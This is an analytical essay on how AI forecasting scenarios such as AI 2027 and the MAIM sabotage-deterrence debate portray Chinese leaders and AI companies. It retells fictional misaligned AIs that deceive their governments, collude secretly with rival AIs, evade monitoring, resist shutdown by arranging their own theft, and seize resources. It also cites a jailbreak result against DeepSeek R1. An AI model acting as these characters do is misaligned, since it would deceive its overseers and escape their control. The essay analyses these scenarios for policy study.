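In July DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its owners' knowledge, admits that it cares nothing for China and asks for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs agree on terms and draft a decoy treaty for the public. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, so American leaders sign the treaty knowing that China's AI has betrayed its government. The AIs' bargain also sets terms for overthrowing the Chinese government. In 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China,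 the Party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup aided by drones removes the Party from power.

In a footnote, AI 2027 argues that American officials couldn't have convinced Chinese leaders by repeating the warning under an AI lie detector, because China wouldn't trust an American detector and DeepCent-2 could rig a Chinese one. The footnote assumes that the White House would want to convince them, although after July the White House gains from their ignorance. Chinese leaders were wrong to think the June warning was a trick, but right that Washington would trick them if it could. The regime change that the General Secretary fears in the race ending happens in the slowdown ending.

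### Washington at the same decisions

The two governments face several of the same choices, a few months apart.

| Decision | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The other side wants limits on AI | Ignores overtures in August 2027; refuses the pause offer in November (race ending) | Receives no American offer of a pause |
| Its own best model may be misaligned | Votes 6–4 in October 2027, to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other | Orders a quick remedy in January 2028 and continues (slowdown ending) |
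| An adviser or rival suggests a safer course | President rejects Safer-3's option of a compromise in February 2028 (slowdown ending) | Runs the American tests in June 2028 and trusts the result (slowdown ending) |
| AIs have produced much of the evidence that a superhuman model is safe | OpenBrain proceeds in April 2028 although some staff beg for more time (slowdown ending) | Party relies on DeepCent-2 by June 2028 (slowdown ending) |

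China asks for limits more often than America does, and America turns down the only firm offer. When the AI Futures Project summarises the story's lessons, it uses the United States as its example of a country that cuts corners under pressure. Many readers take away a different impression. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the thriller about an arms race with China overwhelms the safety message, and that the story fails to make officials take a pause seriously.

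As the last row of the table shows, Chinese leaders go ahead with DeepCent-2 on much the same kind of evidence that OpenBrain has for Safer-4. By April 2028 OpenBrain's human researchers can't keep up with their AIs. The safety case for Safer-4, a structured argument that it is safe, seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it. The researchers know that if Safer-4 is misaligned they will find out too late, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The Americans have more reason for confidence, because they spent months on models whose reasoning people could read. Still, neither government can check whether its AI is aligned before deciding. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, while DeepCent-2 is not.

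### Compute, expertise or politics?

Alignment succeeds only in America, and the story offers three possible reasons.

OpenBrain could slow down and still win because it could get more compute. It lost its lead within about two months, then regained it with chips from its former competitors. China had centralised its compute early, which brought DeepCent close to OpenBrain. But with about three-quarters of that compute already committed to DeepCent by August 2027, the Party had no similar reserve to fall back on if DeepCent paused. Compute does not explain why the Americans chose to slow down, however, because the committee voted in October and OpenBrain only acquired the extra chips in November.

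Politics has more to do with the American committee's vote to slow down. The committee acts out of its own fear of misalignment and under "immense public pressure", after a whistleblower, a newspaper and congressional subpoenas have made the matter public. In China, DeepCent's suspicions reach only the Party leadership, and no newspaper or legislator appears in the story to press the point. But the same leak and public anger also precede the race ending, in which the American committee votes the other way. America's open political system leads to a close vote on slowing down, and two committee members decide the result.

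The gap in expertise is real, but it could have been closed. After the vote, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside specialists, and hundreds more join over the following months. By January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, an aligned model about as capable as Agent-4 had been in October. That same month, DeepCent is looking for a way to align its own model without losing much performance, but no one in the story proposes giving it OpenBrain's method. Sharing the method would have revealed a good deal about how OpenBrain trains its models, which is a serious disadvantage in a race. But a misaligned Chinese superintelligence endangers Americans too, and Washington doesn't offer help until June, when DeepCent-2 can tamper with it.

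Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and needs some luck. They also chose to give that luck only to the country in the lead, and this plot choice is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers could do with the same time and tools. They could have written a third ending in which the President accepts the General Secretary's offer in November 2027. The team came closer to that in 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the two countries agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions.

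### What critics said, and what the authors answered

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, raised the most pertinent objections in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He doubts that China will "wake up", because societies seldom change their minds suddenly without a large event. He thinks China is content to be a fast follower slightly behind the frontier, and he expects Xi Jinping to aim at "keeping pace" in 2027 without any firm view about superintelligence. He also thinks the theft of Agent-2 is unlikely, because China would rather quietly collect algorithms than use up its spies on stealing weights.

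Harms also doubts that either Xi or Donald Trump would take misalignment as seriously as the leaders in the story do. In his experience, how much people worry about it depends heavily on what they already believed. He expects men who have spent their lives managing other people to treat a disobedient AI as a management problem and call for better oversight, when they need a different kind of mind. If he is right, the scared General Secretary is one of the story's less believable characters, and the story portrays both Beijing and Washington too favorably. The race ending would still work without the General Secretary, since the President refuses him anyway, but the slowdown ending relies more on the American leaders who vote to stop Agent-4. Harms accordingly regards the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

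He expects a stronger China than AI 2027 depicts, perhaps level with America or even ahead by August 2027, once it has centralised its research. In a round-up of reactions a few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues listed his objection about China but did not answer it, though they answered several of his other points. They said many people shared his doubts about America's lead and promised a separate post.

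The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that "it all comes down to compute". It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expects these shares to hold through 2027. In the story, China stays within three to six months of the United States because it puts most of its chips into one project, while American companies divide theirs. *Why America Wins* argues that more researchers wouldn't help China much, because experiments need chips. By its calculation, even a thousandfold increase in research talent, all of it as good as the best people now working, would speed up progress only 25 times. Scott Alexander, a co-author, has since put the American advantage in compute at ten to one and growing, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

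These are good reasons to expect China to be behind in 2027, but they don't answer Harms's doubts about what Chinese leaders would believe. They also depend on the date. The AI Futures Project concedes that if the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s, China will be in a strong position, with its own chips and plenty of electricity. The General Secretary might then have a lead to protect when an American president asks for a pause. *AI 2027* only shows how he behaves when China is behind or roughly level, so he never has to give up a lead.

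*Why America Wins* says its authors would be happiest if both countries stopped racing. For readers who care more about winning, it recommends strict enforcement of chip export controls on China. In the story, those controls help give OpenBrain the lead it needs to slow down and survive. They also help convince Beijing that it will never catch up. Because of that belief, China's leaders consider war in December 2027, and a month later DeepCent thinks it can't risk stopping.

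## What does the mutual-sabotage deterrence proposal need Chinese leaders to believe?

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider going to war once they expect a permanent American lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues think any great power would react in much the same way, and they base their policy on that expectation. They warn Washington against a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, arguing that China "would not sit idle".

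### Two ways to lose

MAIM, the arrangement they expect instead, relies on threats of sabotage, which could range from cyberattacks to physical strikes. A rival's superintelligence endangers a government whether or not the rival keeps control of it, so the government doesn't have to settle how likely loss of control is before it acts.

The proposal's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without suffering a devastating reply. The resemblance is loose, because a country that did not attack in the Cold War could expect to survive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AGI race, shows when attacking in such a standoff is better than waiting. It is better only if victory is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is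 the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of attacking. If π is 10% and *I* is small, victory has to be worth about nine times the damage from retaliation, which is rare.

A country that trails in an AGI race has no such safe option in the model. If the leader aligns its AGI, the follower is left with roughly nothing, and if the leader fails, the follower suffers the full catastrophe too. Nor can the follower retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, the follower would strike earlier, while it still can. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety describe MAIM as preemption, which doesn't depend on retaliation or even on anyone finding out who was responsible.

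TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the article that announced the paper, infers how Chinese leaders would act from how the United States might. It supposes that China is on the cusp of self-improving superintelligence and concludes that the United States might rationally threaten Chinese datacenters with cyberattack. It then expects Xi Jinping to do the same if the positions are reversed, without considering his own views.

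Aschenbrenner also infers Chinese leaders' attitudes from the situation they face, but his plan ultimately needs them to think differently. It ends with China accepting a promise of good behaviour from an America that has already won the race. Hendrycks and Khoja think no rival would be reassured by such a promise, so rivals would act before anyone had won.

### Careful about America's AI, careless about its own?

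Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a much less careful kind of official, who would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They say such officials could exist in any government, and contrast this tolerance for risk with Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic test.

Compton set his limit during a war, when American physicists feared a German bomb, so competition doesn't automatically raise a government's tolerance to ten per cent. But he never had to make a hard choice to stay within that limit, because his colleagues calculated that ignition was practically impossible. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so an official who wants to carry on can pick whichever estimate allows it.

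Beijing could be both cautious and reckless about AI risk without contradicting itself. Its leaders could push on with their own project while risking war to sabotage an equally dangerous American one, because only the Chinese project would offer them something in return. Suppose that either country's project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control and a 90% chance of making its owner dominant. For Beijing, the 10% chance of catastrophe would come with a 90% chance of victory if the project were Chinese, but a 90% chance of subjugation if it were American.

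So one leadership can fit both descriptions, but a Chinese attack on an American datacenter would then be almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders believe about AI risk. A 90% chance of subjugation is reason enough for sabotage, so Beijing might do everything MAIM predicts without worrying about misalignment at all. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that even a leading country's allies would have grounds for grave concern, since loss of control would threaten them too. An ally's alarm would be better evidence of fear of AI itself, because the ally has less to fear from an American victory.

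These descriptions are harder to combine when the United States is making the threats. MAIM is mutual, so American threats must also restrain a Chinese project, and leaders who prefer a 10% chance of catastrophe to second place may not give up the race for fear of a damaged datacenter. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a government that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would not be worth the consequences. If sabotage could reliably stop a project, the leaders' willingness to take risks would hardly matter, because they would have little chance of winning however much risk they accepted.

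Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do this. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, including those for *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotage each other in secret. This slows both sides, but he had not seen it halt AI development, even when players used physical strikes. He admits that the sample is small. If he is right, the threat has to include wider punishment, and how much risk Chinese leaders will bear then matters a great deal.

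Within days of the paper's release, three analysts at RAND, an American research organization, raised a related problem. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a government loses much the same thing whether it halts its own programme or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a government like that. It would have to spend money on protecting its datacenters, it might choose less dangerous methods of research, and if it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They also doubt that any state would press on at all costs. They may be right, but if one did, these benefits would fall well short of preventing a race to superintelligence.

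### The argument in premises

Oscar Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restated the case for MAIM as three premises, with the United States in the lead:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development to prevent this.
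3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

If all three premises hold, the United States will not build superintelligence on its own. Almost total disempowerment means that the CCP has fallen or that China is no longer a great power. Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70%, and each of the others about 60% given that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that all three hold.

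Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American development by at least six months. The 60% is therefore the chance that China would attack and that the attacks would work, so the chance that it would at least try must be higher.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue both that MAIM will happen and that it should, while Delaney is estimating only whether it will. Someone could think MAIM is the safest course available but expect Beijing not to play its part, and would then advise trying to change Beijing's mind.

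The first two premises assume that the Chinese leadership will expect superintelligence, see an American one as a threat to its own survival, notice the project in time, and accept the danger of escalation. Delaney treats China as a single actor throughout and considers this somewhat accurate. The assumption is convenient for this argument because, without it, the people who notice the project might not be the ones who decide how to respond.

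### Does Beijing expect superintelligence?

In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a government would have to be very confident about superintelligence to attack a nuclear power over it, and that accepting it as a theoretical possibility wouldn't be enough. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will scale up to superintelligence. If the sceptics prevail but are wrong, an American superintelligence could take China by surprise.

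Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little reason to spy on a rival's AI companies or prepare attacks on datacenters, respectively, because that is their job even when little is at stake. They also say that many American national security analysts understand the strategic importance of AI, and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert to it.

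The point about agencies is a good reason to think that someone in Beijing probably has a plan. But a spy agency can draw up a plan without believing in superintelligence, while the leaders who order its use must believe in something close to it. As for the analysts, the assumption is prudent for an American planner who doesn't want to underestimate an opponent, but it is poor support for a forecast that the opponent will act.

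Work from 2026 mostly supports the critics, at least for now. Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND commentators, addressed the subject again that February in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says most reports on official Chinese perceptions agree that Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They regard the competition as gradual and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

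Rendall and colleagues notice that this complacency leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but also makes them less likely to start a preventive war over it. A Chinese leader who is unaware of the danger won't slow AI development at home or attack anyone else's datacenters.

Chinese leaders' beliefs could change quickly. Mazarr allows that a single dramatic threshold on the way to superintelligence could change them, and Delaney's 70% estimate assumes that China's awareness will grow greatly in the next few years. For MAIM to work, Beijing must become convinced while the American project can still be stopped, and early enough for Washington to know this and be deterred.

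### Would an American superintelligence threaten its survival?

Chinese leaders could expect superintelligence without expecting it to be fatal to them, depending on how far China is behind the United States. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind in early 2025, and thought it could probably steal an American model if it wanted one. A defender of the paper, commenting below their article, accepted the point about the gap but argued that six months becomes a huge lead if AI research speeds up enough. The commenter also suggested that stealing model weights is arguably itself a way of sabotaging a rival's project, because it narrows the gap.

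China also has nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable all of them before China could respond, and that if a few dozen warheads survived, other countries could not simply dictate to China. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country with superhuman AI scientists could undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Mazarr doubts that such a moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a working weapon, so neither country would face a sudden, general defeat.

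All these objections concern domination. A misaligned American superintelligence would endanger China even if China were only a week behind and had every missile intact, so fear of losing control of AI does give Chinese leaders some reason for sabotage. But a China that had kept pace would be running much the same risk in its own datacenters, and destroying the American ones would leave that risk in place. The sensible remedy would be for both countries to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game theory paper, argues that if states think losing control would be bad enough, a moratorium serves their own interest and the race is no longer the natural outcome.

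MAIM thus combines two fears that would lead Beijing to want different things. Chinese leaders would want the American project to fail if they mainly feared American dominance, but they would want every project, including their own, to fail if they mainly feared AI.

### Could it tell in time?

Spying on American AI companies may be the easiest thing MAIM requires of China. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that China probably has a simpler task than the United States, because security at Western laboratories remains lax and an authoritarian state can watch its own researchers more closely. But the most visible signs of progress, such as chips and datacenters, are unreliable because much of the progress comes from algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less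 to develop than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it surprised them.

Arnold argues that a government could miss a project that is about to produce superintelligence, or attack a harmless project that it mistakes for a dangerous one. He fears that the first error would seem so dangerous that a frightened government would risk the second. In his example, China buys chips for a nationwide cloud service, and Washington mistakes the purchases for a surge towards superintelligence. Beijing could make the same mistake about an American cloud provider.

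Beijing would also have to know which AI activities should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks proposes fully autonomous AI research as a red line. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, because the step from an acceptable use of AI, such as autonomous software development, to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, could be very short. He and others also point to salami slicing, in which a country advances in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. Hendrycks himself is not very definite about the trigger. He answered "It would depend" when a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superhuman skill at hacking or at designing biological weapons would be enough to set off MAIM.

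Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and rivals have seemed reluctant to test the limit. They also note that most projections put the time from autonomous AI research to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to act.

Vague red lines can deter when everyone agrees that the outcome would be terrible, as with a national blackout. There is no such agreement yet about automated AI research. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues could argue that the early stages of AI-driven AI progress were perhaps already visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. A Chinese official who took the red line seriously would have to decide how much more automation is too much, and officials might well disagree.

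### Would it risk a war?

Even if Chinese leaders are convinced and well informed, they still have to act against a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

Suppose Beijing thinks a nuclear war would be about as bad as what sabotage is meant to prevent, which is the American project ending in China's subjugation or in catastrophe. Sabotage is then worth it, roughly speaking, only if it is more likely to prevent that outcome than to start a nuclear war. Leaders who see an 80% chance of that outcome without sabotage, and a 50% chance that sabotage would prevent it, would accept up to a 40% risk of war (80% times 50%). Leaders who put the first chance at 10% would accept only up to 5%,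 even with the same tolerance for risk and the same chance of successful sabotage.

A government can also choose its method of sabotage. Delaney ranks the possible actions by severity and expects China to be far less likely to take the more extreme ones. Cyberattacks are already a normal part of relations between great powers, so even a sceptical leadership might try them, though it would be less likely to use missiles. This is a problem for MAIM, because the attacks that Beijing would most readily make are also the least likely to stop a determined American programme. Mazarr, restating the RAND commentary, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

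Distrust and precedent both support Hendrycks and his colleagues. Delaney observes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, and could hardly commit in advance not to do so once it was dominant. Governments take large risks to protect their sovereignty. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a similar gamble would be especially likely if the other side's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

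Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that without cooperation, rational states would escalate anyway, and that an agreed ladder of responses would make escalation less chaotic. The RAND critique predicts the opposite, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other with near-paranoia. Who is right depends on what Chinese leaders believe before either Beijing or Washington adopts a policy. If they already feel an existential threat, rules for sabotage could reduce tensions. If they don't, an American doctrine that treats AI projects as targets might convince them that they face one.

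Some Americans do reason as MAIM predicts. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests strikes on Chinese datacenters to keep China from reaching AGI first, according to the summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). This supports the half of the comparison in TIME about how Washington might respond, but it doesn't show whether anyone with authority in Beijing thinks the same way, which is the half that needed evidence.

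### Should anyone try to convince Beijing?

If MAIM depends on Chinese leaders' beliefs, its supporters have a reason to try to influence those beliefs. One policy Delaney lists for people who prefer MAIM to an American sprint is raising China's awareness of the risks of a race. People who prefer the sprint should instead reassure China that America won't use its lead to crush it.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states to attack each other over AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, the paper finds that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Import AI warns that advising governments about powerful AI could therefore backfire, since a well-informed leader may be more dangerous than an ignorant one.

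How serious the trap is depends on what the leader learns about superintelligence. A leader who learns only that it would be powerful has a motive both to sabotage the American project and to speed up the Chinese one. A leader who also learns that its makers might lose control of it has a reason to hold back at home. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to commit sabotage would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI. That seems right if the leader fears losing control. A leader concerned only with the power of superintelligence might agree while China was behind, then lose interest once sabotage had brought the two countries level.

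Some critics want to make sabotage ineffective instead of making the threat of it credible. Mazarr proposes that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that the United States disperse and defend its own projects so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend greater resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Karl Mueller had been one of the RAND commentators in 2025.

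These plans suit the Chinese leaders Mazarr describes, who expect a long, gradual competition. They would look threatening to the leaders Hendrycks and his colleagues describe, because leaders who expected subjugation would have fewer choices short of war once sabotage could no longer work. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. A well-defended American datacenter also would not protect China from a misaligned system inside it.

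## How do later scenarios portray Chinese AI companies?

Hendrycks and his critics mostly treat China as a single actor, and in *AI 2027* the Party is already directing DeepCent by the time anyone suspects the company's model. Writers in 2026 could describe how particular Chinese companies behaved and compare them with American ones, because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others had released models that anyone could download and test.

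### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the policy paper *2028* in May 2026. It describes two ways the world might look in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. Which one comes about depends mostly on what the US government does about computer chips.

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its export controls, made smuggling harder and cut off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign datacenters. It has also curbed distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and every company at the frontier is American. China doesn't get models similar to the 2028 American releases until 2029 or 2030.

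In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China has put AI to use faster than America has. Huawei and Alibaba run datacenters around the world that offer cheaper models, and Chinese military hackers have broken into more critical infrastructure in most countries. The paper's introduction says Chinese companies overtake America in this scenario, but in the scenario itself their models stay slightly behind.

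Nobody loses control of an AI system in either of Anthropic's 2028 scenarios. Misalignment doesn't come up, so no Chinese official or executive has to decide what to do about it. The second scenario is bad because the Party gets AI that works as intended, which was also Aschenbrenner's main fear. Anthropic gives its view of Chinese attitudes to catastrophic risk only in the argument around the scenarios.

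That argument mostly treats the companies as part of the CCP. Anthropic describes Chinese AI labs as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the CCP. It also imagines a Chinese company being the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic writes that the CCP "would have had first access" to the model, which implies that the company's executives would have had no say.

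On export controls, however, Anthropic does distinguish Chinese companies from officials. It cites company executives who say that a chip shortage is holding them back, and it discounts claims by officials and state media that the controls are futile, on the grounds that they are probably trying to influence American policy. That may be right, but executives who want to buy American chips also have a reason to stress how much the chips matter. Companies and officials can presumably differ about safety as well as chips.

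### Seven developers and one Party

The fullest case for treating the companies as arms of the Party comes from *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the think tank CNAS rather than a scenario. Remler bases the case on Chinese law. A 2017 law requires every organization and citizen to support the state's intelligence work. AI companies must register their public products with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, and the authorities can inspect training data and model parameters. Remler concludes that "any company can function as an instrument of state power" and that none has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party.

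He then describes seven companies that have little else in common. DeepSeek is the research project of a hedge fund, and its chief executive presents it as a pure research lab devoted to AGI. Moonshot and Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University with similar ambitions, but Zhipu earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises and is close to the government. MiniMax has recently listed its shares in Hong Kong, as has Zhipu. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent build AI into their shopping, social media and messaging businesses. (The report's summary lists Baidu in place of ByteDance.)

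These differences hardly affect Remler's conclusions, because the law applies to all seven. The law would let the Party demand DeepSeek's best model for the army, but it doesn't settle day-to-day matters such as who decides how long DeepSeek tests that model first, or whether its engineers would report a worrying result. These matter more for loss of control, and a hedge fund's research lab may well handle them differently from a company that depends on state contracts.

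Remler separates the risks that arise when the Party uses AI directly from those that arise when Chinese AI spreads abroad, which he says can happen "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger." The second kind would exist even if every Chinese developer were independent of the Party.

Remler rates the risks by what Chinese systems can already do, regardless of how far ahead American systems are. He finds Chinese systems useful for individual stages of a cyberattack and possibly close to running whole attacks. He considers them still immature for most military purposes, and worrying but uncertain as an aid to making biological weapons. He leaves uncontrolled behaviour by AI mostly to other researchers, since it may not be specific to Chinese systems. This is sensible, but it means that his high ratings mostly don't cover the danger at the centre of the race scenarios.

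Remler's report cites MiniMax's March 2026 statement that its M2.7 model had handled an estimated 30 to 50% of the work of its own development. A scenario writer would emphasize this, since an intelligence explosion would begin with something like it, but Remler mentions it only as a sign of how AI could speed up Chinese research.

### Are the companies less careful?

Anthropic and Remler think that Chinese companies are less careful than American ones, and they have evidence. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether its models would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, on one version of DeepSeek's R1.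 The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

Remler reports that on one test of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98% to 6% when a new generation came out, and that of ByteDance's models fell from 96% to 7%. The rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the drop. He infers that Chinese developers patch their models to match published scores rather than building safety in from the start. He also writes that they "have done nothing" about biological risks, but this seems to conflict with his report that recent models from Alibaba and Moonshot refuse such questions at high rates.

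Most of this evidence is about misuse rather than misalignment. Whether a model refuses criminals' requests doesn't show whether it is aligned or whether its owner can control it. The results still have some bearing on loss of control, because a company that neglects a cheap test for a well-known danger is probably not spending much on expensive tests for an obscure one. It might be testing in private, but with so little published, outsiders can't give it much credit for that.

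The evidence also concerns conduct, so it can't establish what anyone at these companies believes. Anthropic says that growing numbers of researchers in Chinese companies and policy circles worry about AI safety, but that their concern has not produced practices comparable to American ones. It doesn't explain why. The worried researchers may be too junior to decide anything, or their employers may feel they can't spare scarce chips for safety work while they are behind. In the second case, a wider American lead might make the companies even less careful.

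The recovery in refusal rates is more encouraging than Remler allows. If Chinese companies respond to embarrassment, outsiders have a way to push them to test for misalignment, even if the companies fixed their scores only to protect their reputations and remain indifferent to bioweapons.

Anthropic competes with these companies for customers, and it is one of three American developers that have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models. It recommends fewer chips for Chinese companies, a law to make clear that such distillation is illegal, and government help for exports of American AI, all of which would be good for its business. These interests don't make the test results wrong, and the most striking result comes from CAISI rather than Anthropic. They are a stronger reason for caution where the paper offers little evidence, as with its claim about safety talks.

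### Would a bigger lead make talks easier?

Anthropic supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety and says that the prospects for it "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage." It argues mainly that a lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on issues including AI governance, and that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make both governments reluctant to regulate. The paper gives no example of a technological lead that produced cooperation on safety.

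The first reason is doubtful because an agreement needs two willing parties. A China two years behind would probably want to slow down, as the General Secretary does in *AI 2027*, but America would have less reason to agree. The earlier arithmetic about the General Secretary's offer implies that a likely winner should keep racing unless it sees a substantial risk of catastrophe, while two countries with even chances should both prefer a pause if they see any risk. The second reason is the usual argument that races make people careless, and it applies to both countries.

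Anthropic could reply that it means engagement in general, much of which would require the leading country to give up far less than a pause would. Experts can compare methods of testing for dangerous behaviour without anyone giving up a lead. A long lead would also make cheating less useful to the country behind, as Aschenbrenner argued. These are fair points, but they support modest technical cooperation and, at most, an agreement on American terms.

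China may not want an agreement on American terms. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a round-up of responses to a later scenario, includes the commentator Yishan's view that Beijing might accept equality in AI but would reject any deal that enshrined American superiority. If Yishan is right, a serious agreement is least likely under the conditions in Anthropic's first scenario. Remler is sceptical of cooperation for another reason, calling its advocates "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power.

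### DeepCent steals a model that wants to leave

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the Chinese characters have to make decisions about misalignment. A participant in MATS, an AI safety research programme, wrote this variation on *AI 2027* with substantial help from Lifland and Kokotajlo. The two main changes are that OpenBrain has two close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and that the misaligned Agent-4 resists being shut down.

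DeepCent begins 2027 more than six months behind. The Party has spies in all three American companies, learns what Agent-2 can do and directs its hackers to steal the weights. DeepCent fine-tunes the stolen model and calls it Deep-1. Nobody in the story asks whether Agent-2 is safe to build on. Deep-1 turns out to be misaligned. OpenBrain's models were misaligned too, so at least part of the problem may have come from the stolen model.

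In September, Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain may shut it down, so it arranges for the next Chinese theft to succeed. By then Deep-1 runs DeepCent's security, writes its training code and chooses its experiments. DeepCent's staff suspect that Washington may have tampered with the stolen model, but they trust Deep-1 to examine it. They give Deep-1 the new weights and let it learn from them freely, with an instruction to be careful in case of "American trickery". Deep-1 evades their monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and agrees to work with it.

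Meanwhile, the White House orders tests of Agent-4, concludes that it is more likely than not misaligned and shuts it down. Chinese researchers study the published results with help from Deep-1, which misleads them. Most are uncertain but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, better aligned than its American replacement. Their theory is that Washington got rid of it because it wouldn't serve American domination. This appeals to Chinese leaders, who already believed that the United States wanted to dominate the world.

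DeepCent then freezes every running version of Agent-4 because it can't rule out that the model would sabotage it. This is fairly cautious, since a company indifferent to misalignment would have kept the model running. But DeepCent loses little by the freeze. Deep-1, which DeepCent renames Deep-2, has by now learned enough to be nearly as capable as Agent-4, and DeepCent keeps Agent-4's weights in case it changes its mind. The Americans lose more by being cautious, because they give up their most capable model, on stronger evidence, and fall behind China for the first time.

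Readers therefore can't tell from the two decisions which country tolerates more risk. DeepCent acted on a weaker suspicion, but it also gave up less by acting. It froze only the model it distrusted, and the model it trusted was also misaligned.

In December, China and Russia warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. This looks like the deterrence that Hendrycks and his colleagues predict. By then, however, Deep-2 has great influence in the Party and is trying to turn humans against each other, so the threat is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do on their own. They later sign a treaty that at first shuts down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. Deep-2 uses the same negotiations to secure half of outer space for itself without telling them. As in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Party eventually loses power.

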